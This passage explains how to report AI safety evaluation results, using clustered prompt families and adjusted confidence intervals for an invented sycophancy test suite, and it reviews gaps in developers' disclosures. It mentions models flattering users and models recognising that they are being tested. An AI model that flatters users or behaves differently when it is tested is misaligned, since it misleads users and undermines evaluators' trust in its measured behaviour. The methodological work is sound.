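*BioDisclose* (2026), which tests whether models reveal dangerous biomedical information, is a good example of clear reporting. Its 480 prompts present 24 scenarios in 20 ways each. The main analysis calculates one rate per scenario and bases its intervals and comparisons on those 24 rates.

Kaur proposes a 22-field template for reporting tests in which no harmful answers appeared. Most of it also works for reporting a measured rate. The table fills in the most relevant fields for the invented suite and adds fields for the number of families and for the errors that the interval leaves out.

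| Field | Invented suite |
|---|---|
| Behavior | Sycophancy toward users in short chats |
| Procedure | Fixed prompts, written in advance |
| Unit of analysis | Family of prompts based on one scenario |
| Families | 40 |
| Variations | 25 per family, 1,000 prompts in total |
| Answers per prompt | 1 |
| Sycophantic answers | 100 |
| Correlation within families | 0.3 |
| Effective sample size | 122 |
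| 95% interval, ignoring families | 8.1%–11.9% |
| 95% interval, adjusted for families | 4.7%–15.3% |
| Errors not included | Effects of a shared format, biased judging, recognition of the test |
| Claim supported | In new short chats of the same kind, the model is sycophantic about 10% of the time, and plausibly between 5% and 15% |

With only 40 families, the larger multiplier given earlier would widen the adjusted interval slightly, to 4.5%–15.5%. Kaur also accepts an adjusted interval from generalized estimating equations, a regression method for clustered data, instead of the beta-binomial model. When families are the same size, these equations give essentially the clustered standard error.

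The last row shows which of the suite's possible intervals applies. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US standards agency NIST, likewise asks evaluators to state whether an accuracy figure covers only a benchmark's own questions or similar questions in general.

Evaluators should also settle two items in Kaur's template before relying on a clean result. They need to know how often the test detects the behavior in a model known to have it, such as one trained to flatter users, and they need to decide how strong the evidence has to be. If releasing an unsafe model would be 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and the model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe before testing, a clean result has to be at least 100 times as likely from a safe model as from an unsafe one. If a safe model has a harm rate of 0.5% and an unsafe one has a rate of 1%, that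 would take 915 independent prompts, or about 3,700 prompts with the invented suite's families and correlation.

Software can do most of these calculations. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) presents a free Python library that calculates intervals and comparisons between models from a table of scores. The library includes a cluster bootstrap, but its standard intervals for yes-or-no scores assume independence, so the user has to know which prompts belong together. Its planning tool has a setting for the correlation between two models' results on the same prompt. Entering the invented suite's 0.3 there would not account for the suite's families.

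### What developers disclose

In a preliminary review of nine public documents from AI developers, Kaur found that none gave the dependence structure needed to interpret a harm rate, so readers could not correct for correlation themselves. Only one reported result included exact numbers of both harmful outcomes and trials. The documents include system cards and technical reports for GPT-4, Claude, Gemini and Llama models, and date from 2023 to May 2025, so the review doesn't show what developers report now. It also can't show whether developers accounted for correlation in unpublished calculations.

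Reports often omit more basic information too. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) examined about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models and found that 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric lacked at least one basic detail needed to reproduce the result. These details include settings such as temperature, which are much easier to record than the correlation between prompts. The gap was widest in developers' reports on their own models.
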